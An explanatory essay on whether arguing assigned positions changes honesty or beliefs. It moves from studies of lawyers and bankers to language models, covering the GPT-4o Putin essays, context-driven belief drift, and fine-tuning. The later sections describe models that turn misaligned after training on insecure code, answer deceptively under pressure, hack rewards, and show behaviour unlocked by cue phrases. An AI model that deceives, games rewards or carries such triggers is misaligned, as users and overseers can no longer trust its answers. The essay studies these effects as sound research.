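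The lawyers also rated eight statements that treat negotiation as a kind of game, with opponents to beat and rules that mean nothing outside it. One was that people's conduct in a negotiation reveals nothing about what they are really like. Most lawyers tended to disagree, and the average rating was 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who agreed more were less willing to disclose the truth in all three cases, but the difference was modest. A lawyer one standard deviation higher on the game scale scored about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale of willingness to disclose, after allowing for answers to a questionnaire on moral character.

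Cohen and colleagues suggest that training students to "think like a lawyer" could reduce honesty if it teaches them to see negotiation as a game. Their data can't test this because lawyers answered everything in one survey. A lawyer who already keeps quiet about opponents' mistakes may describe negotiation as a game to excuse it. The researchers preregistered the survey, but they recruited largely through their own contacts, more than half the sample practised in Pennsylvania, and nobody had any money at stake.

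Research on law students comes a little closer to testing whether people would lie for their own benefit. Australasian Lawyer reported on a survey, led by Richard Moorhead of University College London, of 441 students in England and Wales and 569 in the United States. The students imagined being a lawyer a few hours short of the total needed for a bonus of £3,000 or $5,000. About one in four said they would consider billing for hours they had not worked. But these students had barely begun to practise law, so their answers are better evidence of how honest people are when they enter the profession than of how the profession changes them.

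Law students do not stand out when they report on their own past behaviour either. The Society Pages gives figures from a survey of 5,331 graduate students in the United States and Canada between 2002 and 2004. In the survey, 56% of business students said they had cheated in some way in the previous year, compared with 45% of law students, 43% of arts students and 39% of those in the humanities and social sciences. Such figures are hard to compare, because the most dishonest students may also be the least likely to admit to cheating.

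No published experiment appears to have paid practising lawyers according to coin tosses or die rolls that only they could see. The debating tournaments would have been a good place for this kind of experiment, but the researchers there gave debaters no chance to profit from a lie.

### Reminding bankers of their job

Researchers have tested, with money at stake, whether thinking about their professional role changes how bankers behave in a task unrelated to their work. That makes bankers useful here, although they don't perform or defend assigned opinions as actors and lawyers do.

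In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. Half of them, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them and what they did there. The others answered questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew beforehand which side would win about $20 on each toss. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid people only if their total was at least as high as that of a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial.

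Honest reports should average 50% wins. The bankers who had not been reminded of their work reported 51.6%, which is compatible with complete honesty, and those who had been reminded of it reported 58.2%. Cohn and colleagues estimate that about 26% of the reminded group cheated. The same procedure made no significant difference among 133 employees from other industries or 222 students asked about banks. The student result counts against the idea that merely thinking about banks, and therefore money, makes people cheat. The researchers concluded that the culture of banking weakens the norm of honesty, but according to a University of Zurich summary (2014), the study does not show that bank employees in general are dishonest.

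Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with six times as many bankers, at two commercial banks, and with people in other jobs. The figures in the table are percentages of tosses that people reported as wins.

| Group | Not reminded of work | Reminded of work | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers in the 2014 study (128) | 51.6 | 58.2 | +6.6 |
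| Bankers, Asia Pacific (620) | 53.0 | 54.0 | +1.0 |
| Bankers, Middle East (148) | 54.9 | 56.9 | +2.0 |
| Other employees, Asia Pacific (242) | 54.8 | 58.5 | +3.7 |
| Financial regulators, Middle East (67) | 51.1 | 50.3 | −0.8 |
| Financial regulators, Europe (205) | 52.6 | 52.2 | −0.4 |

None of the differences in the new samples was statistically significant. The largest was among people in Asia Pacific who did not work in banking, so there was no sign that reminders affect bankers in particular.

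The difference between the two studies is not quite enough to show that the first result was a fluke. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect at the original bank between almost nothing and about 13 points, and the effect in the two new banks together between about −1 and +4. Those ranges overlap, and a gap as large as the one between the two studies would arise by chance about one time in nine. If the effect is the same everywhere, the best combined estimate is about 2 points, and it could be zero. Both studies may also be right about the people they tested, if the effect differs between banks.

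Cohn and colleagues argue for the second possibility. In their reply, described in Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019), they point out that their bank had been in several prominent legal disputes over its business practices, and that banks with such a history would be unlikely to volunteer for a replication after the publicity. Rahwan's team agree that this may have happened, which would extend the selection problem to employers. They approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks took part (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, 2019).

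The new studies also offered up to about $140 instead of $200, and told participants that the research concerned "norms and attitudes among professionals", whereas participants in the first study were told it was about life satisfaction. A test of whether the reminder had worked, which counted banking words in a word puzzle, gave a positive result in Asia Pacific but not in the Middle East, where many people answered a puzzle meant to suggest "broker" with "cooker", a local word for an oven. None of these differences seems likely to explain the weak result in Asia Pacific, where the puzzle showed that bankers did have their work in mind.

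A comparison within the 2014 data raises further doubt about the role of banking culture. Rahwan and colleagues note that employees from other industries reported 57.8% wins overall, almost the same share as the bankers who had been reminded of their work. The bankers who had not been reminded stand out for their honesty. The reminder may have brought out a bad professional norm in people who were otherwise unusually honest, or the unreminded group may have had fewer winning tosses by chance, making an ordinary amount of cheating in the reminded group look like an effect of the reminder. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, suggests instead that the reminded bankers were behaving as their job requires, not following a norm that favours cheating.

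Studies of other groups suggest that some roles make people less honest and others make them more honest. Cohn, Maréchal and Noll (2015) found that prison inmates reported heads on 60% of coin tosses, and on 66% when questions had reminded them of their criminal identity. In the first of two experiments in *The Truth-Telling of Truth-Seekers*, fewer scientists exaggerated their wins after a reminder of their profession, but the second experiment gave mixed results. Huber and Huber (2020), in *Bad bankers no more?*, found that 415 finance professionals were more honest when the instructions described a financial decision than when they described an abstract one, but the wording made no difference to students.

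These experiments give moderate support to the idea that people associate a role with certain standards and lean towards those standards when the role is on their mind. The effect seems to be small in most groups and may be absent in many. It also differs from the lasting change that practice is supposed to produce. The bank employees in the 2014 study had worked in the industry for more than eleven years on average, yet when nobody mentioned their work, the coin tosses they reported were about what a fair coin would produce.

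### Whether a known frame protects honesty

Actors and debaters often say that their work cannot make them dishonest, since everybody knows what they are doing. One could set the argument out like this:

1. On a stage, in a courtroom or at a tournament, listeners know that the words come with the role, so the words deceive nobody.
2. Speakers who deceive nobody get no practice in overcoming their reluctance to deceive.
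3. They know where the role ends, and return to ordinary standards when it does.

The claim about listeners holds best in the theatre and at debating tournaments. It also holds for a lawyer's closing speech, but not for much of a lawyer's other work. An opponent who thinks the client cannot work is mistaken, and the fraud in Hinshaw and Alberts's survey could succeed only if the other side believed what the lawyer said. Negotiators may also disagree about what the frame covers. A lawyer who thinks of negotiation as poker can tell herself that a misled opponent should have known better, while he thinks he is dealing with someone bound by professional rules. If only she believes in the frame, it protects nobody and may serve her as an excuse. The survey by Cohen and colleagues fits this, since the lawyers who saw negotiation as a game were less forthcoming.

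The claim about practice is plausible but has no direct test. If guilt keeps people from lying, actors have no guilt to get used to, because their audience expects fiction. The jar experiment offers some indirect support, because advisers' lies grew when the advisers gained from them but not reliably when only their partners did. Actors don't gain from deceiving a listener either. However, the partners were supposedly being misled in both cases, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of who gains than about the effect of what listeners know.

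Openness protects only honesty on this argument. It did not protect debaters' beliefs, which shifted even though a public draw had assigned their sides.

The reminder experiments are mainly relevant to the claim that people leave a role behind. At the bank in the 2014 study, seven questions about work were apparently enough to change what people did in a private game of chance, so a role's standards can affect behaviour unrelated to the role. But the effect depends on what those standards are. The inmates' role is defined by breaking rules, while a scientist's is supposed to reward accuracy. Actors reminded of the stage might think of discipline or learning their lines, and not of misleading people. Lawyers reminded of their work might think of loyalty to the client or of the rule against false statements, and it would be worth knowing which.

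Cohen and colleagues found that lawyers who saw negotiation as a game scored slightly lower on general measures of fairness, conscience and the wish to be a moral person (a correlation of −0.17). If those lawyers kept their conduct at work entirely separate from the rest of their lives, one would expect no correlation. But the correlation is weak, and people with fewer scruples may be more inclined to see negotiation as a game in the first place.

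Comparing people with different amounts of experience is a better way to test whether a career gradually erodes honesty. The lawyers in that survey had practised for 25 years on average, some for less than a year and others since the 1960s. Those with longer careers were no less willing to correct an opponent's mistake. In the 2014 banking data, too, time in the profession was unrelated to the number of wins people reported. Dishonest people may have left both professions early or lost their licences, which would hide some erosion among those who stayed. A sample of 215 lawyers could also miss a correlation weaker than about 0.2. Still, if each year of arguing for clients made lawyers noticeably more willing to deceive, the survey should have shown some difference between new lawyers and those with four decades of practice.

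## Language models that write one-sided text in a conversation

A lawyer brings her past experience to each new case, but a language model's weights stay the same however many one-sided speeches it writes in a conversation. If its answers change partway through, the cause must be either the text in its context or chance, since models choose words partly at random. Researchers have tested whether arguing for one side changes the view a model then gives as its own. They have measured stated opinions and sometimes choices of action, but not whether the model becomes more willing to deceive.

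### GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In October 2024 they used the ordinary ChatGPT website, with memory switched off, to request essays of about 600 words on Vladimir Putin. Using wording from dissonance research, they told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" whether to present Putin as a good or a bad leader, but that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. In the control conversations, they asked for an essay about the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve used in statistics.

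The next message announced an unrelated task and asked for GPT-4o's "true perceptions" of Putin, not ones based on the essay. GPT-4o rated his leadership, impact on Russia, economic policies and vision on a scale from 1 to 7. After each rating, the researchers replaced the question and answer with the next question, so that no rating could influence another, but they kept the essay in the conversation.

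The first study had 150 conversations, 50 for each kind of essay. Average ratings were 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a favourable essay, 1.03 below it after an unfavourable one, and almost exactly at the mean after the control essay on statistics. Compared with the control, the effect was d = 2.2 for favourable essays and d = 1.8 for unfavourable ones.

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. In half of the conversations, the researchers again offered GPT-4o a choice about which essay to write. In the other half, they told it which essay it must write and added "I insist".

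| Rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean | Ordered to write the essay | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| After a favourable essay | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| After an essay on the normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| After an unfavourable essay | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The orders produced shifts of 0.95 and 0.81 relative to the control essay in the same column, and the offers of a choice produced shifts of 1.24 and 1.09 relative to the same controls. Choice made the shift about a third larger in both directions, and neither increase is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 and p = 0.005).

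To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it had a choice, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin. They asked it how satisfying each essay would be to someone who already agreed with it. They did not ask directly about persuasiveness because, in a pilot, Claude 3.5 had consistently refused to rate favourable essays about Putin as persuasive. The ratings differed slightly between the groups, but adjusting for this hardly changed the effect of choice.

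### How large and how steady the effect was

Lehr and colleagues describe their effects as far larger than those in human experiments. That comparison is misleading because Cohen's d divides the difference between groups by the variation within them, and here that variation came from repeated runs of one model, not from different people. In a pilot about the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, all 15 ratings after a freely chosen favourable essay were 5 and all 10 matching control ratings were 4. Because neither group varied, d for that one-point difference would be infinite.

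The shift looks less dramatic in points. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favourable essay than after choosing to write an unfavourable one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. If the two kinds of essay contributed equally to these gaps, each moved the ratings by about 13% to 17% of the scale's range. The figure was about 7% for the students who wrote in favour of tuition fees.

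The pilots also suggest that the effect of choice depends heavily on wording. Lehr and colleagues report 12 pilots and say that most supported the final result. In the first, GPT-4o's average rating of Putin's leadership after an unfavourable essay was 2.1 with a choice and 2.9 without, but after a favourable essay it was 5.1 with a choice and 5.2 without. The third pilot was inconclusive, and a small fourth one, about Xi Jinping, showed no reliable effect of choice. The researchers then added a message asking GPT-4o to confirm that it had, or had not, chosen freely, and another pilot about Xi showed the effect in both directions. They left this message out of the main studies. OpenAI had also updated the model between the early pilots, which may have contributed to the varied results.

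GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership almost exactly 4, "neither good nor bad", in the first pilot's control conversations. If it started from a similar rating in the main studies, neither essay contradicted a firm view. Dissonance theory requires some conflict between the essay and the writer's view, which the students in the human replication had because they were strongly against higher fees at the start.

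### Explaining the effect of choice

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has acquired something that works like the human drive for consistency. They also think it has some functional counterpart of a self, because they believe a choice can matter only if there is somebody to make it. They state that this does not imply consciousness and that the model is probably mimicking people. The preprint's title has "cognitive consistency" where the journal version of *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) has "cognitive dissonance".

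They accept that part of the shift has a simpler cause. A language model continues text, so a favourable rating of Putin is more likely after 600 words praising him. But they argue that this effect should be the same size whether or not the model had a choice.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disagree in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They point out that the instruction is also part of the context, and that small changes in a prompt often alter a model's output in ways that seem strange to people. The two instructions in the Putin study differed in more than how much choice they gave the model. One mentioned both kinds of essay and ended by asking for a case that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader", whereas the other mentioned only one kind and required it. Researchers would have to try many wordings of each instruction to show that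 choice matters, rather than just the particular wording used.

Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study three times, with the model writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. The model's ratings moved towards the essay's position wherever it came from, even when the researchers sent the whole exchange as a single block of text. But these experiments didn't vary whether the writer had a choice, so they explain the basic shift better than the extra third. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues repeat that they claimed mimicry, not sentience, and say that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

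GPT-4o may also have learned how experiments like this one turn out. For decades, textbooks have presented the effect of choice as established, and the researchers' request closely followed the instructions those textbooks describe. A model trained on such accounts could produce the expected result, much as it can finish a well-known story. Thousands of pages describe consistency effects, so it is less surprising than Lehr and colleagues suggest that these effects are embedded in language. No one appears to have tested this explanation, for instance by disguising the experiment so that it no longer resembles the published ones.

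### An effect found in GPT-4o but not in 39 laboratories

Thirty-nine laboratories tested whether it mattered if students chose to write an essay or were ordered to, and found almost no effect (d = 0.02). In GPT-4o, the effect was d = 0.98 after a favourable essay and 0.25 after an unfavourable one.

Lehr and colleagues regard GPT-4o's larger shift when given a choice as humanlike, and its large shift without a choice as atypical of people. In the replication, however, the students' shift hardly depended on choice. GPT-4o therefore resembled the students in shifting without a choice, but differed from them in shifting more with one. This effect of choice does resemble the findings in the older literature. The main text of the preprint cites Pauer and colleagues' reanalysis of the replication data but not the replication itself.

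One could object that GPT-4o received a much firmer order than the students did. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who co-wrote the GPT-4o study, has argued that the replication's low-choice students still felt fairly free, and the order's "I insist" leaves less room for doubt. A firmer order might have produced the effect in students too, but no human experiment of comparable size has shown that it does.

A language model learns from published research, including any distortion caused by small experiments and selective publication. If it then reproduces a published effect, this is weak evidence either that people show the effect or that the model works as people do. Psychologists who use models in place of volunteers could therefore seem to confirm published findings that are wrong.

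Simulations that build in a theory have a related problem. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 play characters in classic experiments, including the one in which students called a dull task fun. Before acting, each character worked through a series of questions. In the series based on Festinger's theory, the character listed its attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts, noted any discomfort and chose a way to resolve it. Another series was based on Bem's theory, and a third on that of Elliot Aronson, who thought people mind inconsistency mainly when it threatens their view of themselves as moral or competent.

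All three series reproduced the classic results, though the researchers had to adjust the scenarios by hand to get stable behaviour. Characters without any such questions showed no attitude change in any experiment. The study shows that each theory can be written as steps for a model to follow, but it gives no evidence that a model takes those steps unprompted. It also can't show which theory is right, because all of them led to the same behaviour. The lack of change in characters without the questions suggests that GPT-4o's pattern may not be general, although the models and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

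### Opinions and actions in longer conversations

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them a longer task, and then asked the same questions again. In one task, two models from different developers debated moral dilemmas and requests that one would accept and the other would refuse. In another, one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In the remaining tasks, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched political topics online. The questions for these tasks covered issues such as gun control and abortion.

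The researchers also tested whether the models' actions changed, by letting them choose between options that implied an opinion. For example, booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of stated views that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. These figures come from tests in which the persuading model relied on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Online research |
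|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

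The models' stated views and actions did not always change together. After debates, GPT-5 changed its stated views more than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more. In the persuasion task, stated views shifted within the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Someone who only asks a model for its opinion could therefore miss a change in how it acts.

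When models read political texts, their stated views shifted toward the views in those texts. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift. The general slant of a long text seems to matter at least as much as its particular facts.

These debates are only loosely comparable with the human ones. Each model wrote one side and read the other, so a changed answer could come from its opponent's arguments rather than its own. The human debaters had moved towards their assigned side before they heard their opponents. Geng and colleagues also chose many of their questions because the models disagreed about them, which gave the models ample opportunity to change their answers. Some answers would have changed anyway through random variation.

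*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that models sometimes reversed their stated position on a political claim when the prompt contained someone else's arguments against it.

### Human mechanisms and their possible counterparts

Self-persuasion has the most obvious counterpart in language models, because a model that writes an essay adds reasons to the text from which it calculates its next answer. Cummins and colleagues in effect compared writing the arguments with only reading them, which the 39-laboratory study had not done. They found that an essay supplied by the user also shifted later answers. Self-persuasion in a model may therefore differ little from persuasion by any other text.

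Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested something close to Bem's self-perception with no essay at all. Eight models rated 78 moral dilemmas from 1 to 7. The researchers then asked again, adding a false note that gave a different rating as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. These are the percentages of cases in which the false rating became more probable than the model's original one:

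| Model | "Your" previous answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100 | 100 | 61 |

In a smaller test, removing the word "your" from the note cut GPT-4o's figure from 81% to 13%. The note contained no arguments, so only its claim about who had given the answer can explain the difference between the columns.

The effect was much weaker in the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models adopted a false answer presented as their own previous answer in 12% to 42% of cases, and attributing it to another AI lowered that rate by only 5 to 27 points. No one appears to have repeated the Putin experiment on newer models, but these results give some reason to expect a smaller effect of authorship or choice. *Who Flips?* (2026) also found a modest effect.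 All seven models tested changed their answers more often when told that they had written a counterargument in an earlier session. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points, and in two of the models it was less than one point.

Self-perception might explain the effect of choice even if the model neither learned about the effect from textbooks nor feels discomfort. Readers usually assume that someone who freely chose to praise Putin likes him more than someone who was required to praise him. A model that has learned this from ordinary writing could make the same assumption about whoever wrote the essay earlier in the conversation, and then continue in that writer's voice. The Putin study doesn't rule out this explanation.

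The counterpart of audience tuning in models is probably sycophancy, their tendency to agree with whatever their users seem to think. Lehr and colleagues asked for "true perceptions" because they worried that requesting a favourable essay would suggest that they liked Putin, but such an instruction may not remove the suggestion. The comparison is weaker for memory, which the human experiments also measured. Students who described Michael could not reread the passages about him, whereas a model would still have them word for word in its context, next to its slanted description. Outside pressure also seems to affect models differently. Students told to match their listener's opinion later recalled Michael without a slant, but ordering GPT-4o to write the essay reduced its shift by only about a quarter.

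Discomfort has no established counterpart in language models. The Putin study recorded ratings but nothing that could count as tension. A model will describe feeling conflicted if someone asks it to, and the characters based on Festinger's theory did so because they were instructed to. These descriptions don't measure a feeling. The lack of a counterpart may matter less to the comparison than it seems, since discomfort did not explain the students' change of opinion.

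### Why a new conversation ends the effect

Writing an essay adds to a model's context but does not change its weights, so a new conversation starts as if the model had never written the essay. Lehr and colleagues' Putin study shows this incidentally. They ran favourable, unfavourable and control conversations on the same accounts on the same days, and GPT-4o's ratings in each conversation followed the essay it had written there, not those it had just written in other conversations.

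Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, came close to testing what happens when a model's own words are removed partway through a conversation. They asked Google's Gemma 3 which of two latitudes was right for a city, then showed it advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with its first answer, contradicted it or was blank. They then asked for a final answer. In some trials the first answer was still visible, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

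Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. It never changed its answer when it could see it and received no contrary advice. When the answer was hidden, the model had no record of it to stay consistent with, so it answered the question again.

These were one-letter answers to factual questions, and nobody appears to have published the same test with an essay. The result would be fairly predictable, because without the essay GPT-4o would have nearly the same input as in the control conversations. A more informative experiment would delete the essay but leave a sentence saying that the model had written it and whether it had a choice. If choice still had an effect, the essay's arguments could not be causing it.

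People cannot run this experiment on themselves, as Kumaran and colleagues note. The student who argued for tuition fees has no copy of her brain from before the debate to answer her friend's question. She can try to disregard what she wrote, but she can't delete it from her memory. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard what it had written, without much success. The Swedish students' opinions had barely moved back after six days, and the debaters still leaned towards their assigned side the next day.

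A new conversation starts fresh unless something carries over from earlier ones. Some chat services save notes about their users and add them to later conversations, and agents that work for days often keep files of their own conclusions. If a one-sided essay ends up in such a file, the model may later read it as a record of its own views. Companies can also train models on saved conversations, in which case the text affects the model's weights.

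## Language models trained to produce falsehoods

Fine-tuning is closer to human practice than a conversation is, because it changes the model's weights and so its effects last. In the simplest kind, a developer supplies thousands of requests, each with a reply. A program adjusts the weights so that the model gives each word of the reply a slightly higher probability.

A model could learn different things from the same examples. If the training replies are only wrong answers about history, the model could learn to repeat those answers, to get history wrong in general, or to mislead people about everything. Any of these would make the training replies more probable, so only tests on other questions can show which one the model learned.

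### Flawed code and its effects elsewhere

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tested what models learn from one narrow kind of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the reply did not mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and extends it.

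The researchers then asked open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled the coding examples. The fine-tuned models praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and answered factual questions falsely. Researchers call such answers misaligned, and call the spread of misalignment from a narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model built for programming.

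Only part of this concerns honesty. A model that recommends fraud as a way to make money gives bad advice, but it may not be saying anything it would otherwise treat as false. The models also scored lower on TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, but that could reflect either lies or mistakes.

### The same code written for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. These models showed no broad misalignment. The researchers suggested that a helpful assistant might well write flawed code for a teacher, whereas giving it without warning to someone who wanted working code suggests malice.

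Dubiński and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1. They also varied which model had written the code, because a model might learn different things from its own replies than from another model's. They put some of their test questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class. The note said that the answer should not contain intentional errors, so it gave the model no reason to answer badly.

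| Misaligned answers (%) | Trained on Claude's code, ordinary questions | Trained on Claude's code, questions with the class note | Trained on GPT-4.1's own code, questions with the class note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had requested the flaws | 57.7 | 64.1 | 44.5 |
| A user had requested them for a class | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0 |

The request greatly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. When GPT-4.1 had been trained on Claude's code, mentioning a class brought some of them back, and 30% of its answers to a question about gender roles were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect. The exact rates also depend on training details. When the researchers prepared the data slightly differently, the 57.7% in the table fell to 35.8%, but the difference between requested and unrequested flaws remained large.

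### Testing honesty after training

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring honesty in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on either correct or faulty replies about programming, mathematics or medicine. They then gave it parts of the MASK test, in which a model is asked about a fact neutrally and again under pressure to deny it. In one scenario, the model talks to customers about a product that investigators have found to contain harmful substances.

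On one part of the test, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on faulty mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On another part, training on faulty code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on faulty mathematics raised it.

In a second test, DeceptionBench, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts that reasoning and the reasoning agrees with what the model outputs when it isn't under pressure.

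| Deceptive answers (%) | Correct replies | Subtly faulty replies | Severely faulty replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 24.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Mathematics | 24.0 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Medicine | 22.2 | 29.4 | 34.5 |

Every model trained on faulty replies was more deceptive than the model trained on correct replies in the same subject. But the original model, with no extra training, scored 26.9%, about the same as the model trained on severely flawed code. The percentages imply that each model was tested on only about 180 cases, so a gap of less than roughly nine points could be due to chance. Only the gap between the models trained on correct and severely faulty medical advice is clearly larger than that.

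Both tests are imperfect measures of willingness to lie. The scenarios often give the model a job and a reason to mislead someone, so a lower score may partly mean that the model more readily adopts whatever role it is given. DeceptionBench also depends on the model writing down its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so a test of this kind could miss deception in such a model.

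Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, trained four models on trivia answers that were false in one subject and accurate in several others. On questions that the original models could answer, the fine-tuned models were wrong 45% to 92% of the time in the chosen subject, depending on the model, and 3% to 5% of the time in the others. The falsehoods stayed mostly in the chosen subject, probably because the models were also trained on accurate answers in the others. In a separate experiment, two models trained on false trivia alone gave more offensive answers to questions about topics such as race and religion.

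The researchers call the wrong answers deceptive, but their test cannot distinguish a lie from a changed belief. A model that now puts a river in the wrong country may no longer retain the correct answer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a related ambiguity when they trained Anthropic's Claude models on new information about Claude's intended character. They supplied the information either as documents or as answers spoken by the assistant. Models trained on the documents recalled the facts better and made up fewer. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar claim in the assistant's own voice can teach a model either that the claim is true or that the assistant tends to make things up. If they are right, training a model to state true things it has no other grounds for believing could teach it to fabricate.

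### Requesting bad behaviour during training

The classroom request suggested a general method called inoculation prompting. A developer who has to train a model on flawed examples adds to each example an instruction to produce the flaw, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the technique with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally a model picks up both habits. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples and to two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. When tested without this instruction, the models gave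 far fewer misaligned answers, though they still wrote insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate study with the same main title, got similar results in four other settings. In one, the programs in the training data passed their tests by cheating, for instance by writing the expected results into the code. When the researchers added a request to cheat to the training prompts, the model learned to solve the problems without learning to cheat when nobody asked.

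Both teams explain this by how unlikely each example is under the model before it trains on it. Training raises the score of the next word in a reply by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a cheating line of code a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary request and 0.60 after a request to cheat. The increase is then proportional to 0.95 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. When the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training changes the weights less, and the model's general character can stay roughly as it was.

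Some experiments support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions worked better the more reliably they produced the bad behaviour before training, though the relationship was noisy. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about writing code had no effect unless it mentioned errors. They also taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then prevented the model from picking up the habit of speaking Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

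Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, tested the idea in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task properly. Models that learned to do this became misaligned in other ways too. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the models during training that such shortcuts were acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude.

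### Instructions that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation reduces a model's bad behaviour when the prompt contains no cue associated with the training, but such a cue can bring the bad behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about being evil. The trained models later gave misaligned answers when given the instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

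In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions included a request for the same unusual answer format. When the researchers later asked the model its name and requested that format, it said Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the new models gave the name almost every time when the test prompt included that instruction, and rarely or never when it didn't. Some models also gave the name when the instruction was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or when they were told never to adopt unexpected characters. When the researchers used a differently worded instruction in training, only very similar wording brought out the name.

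The model had therefore learned to produce the behaviour in response to a cue. Dubiński and colleagues point out that training can make a reply more probable by changing how the model behaves everywhere or only in contexts like the training example. Inoculation makes the second more likely. The behaviour is still broad once the cue appears, and a model trained on flawed code can then give hateful or dangerous answers on any subject.

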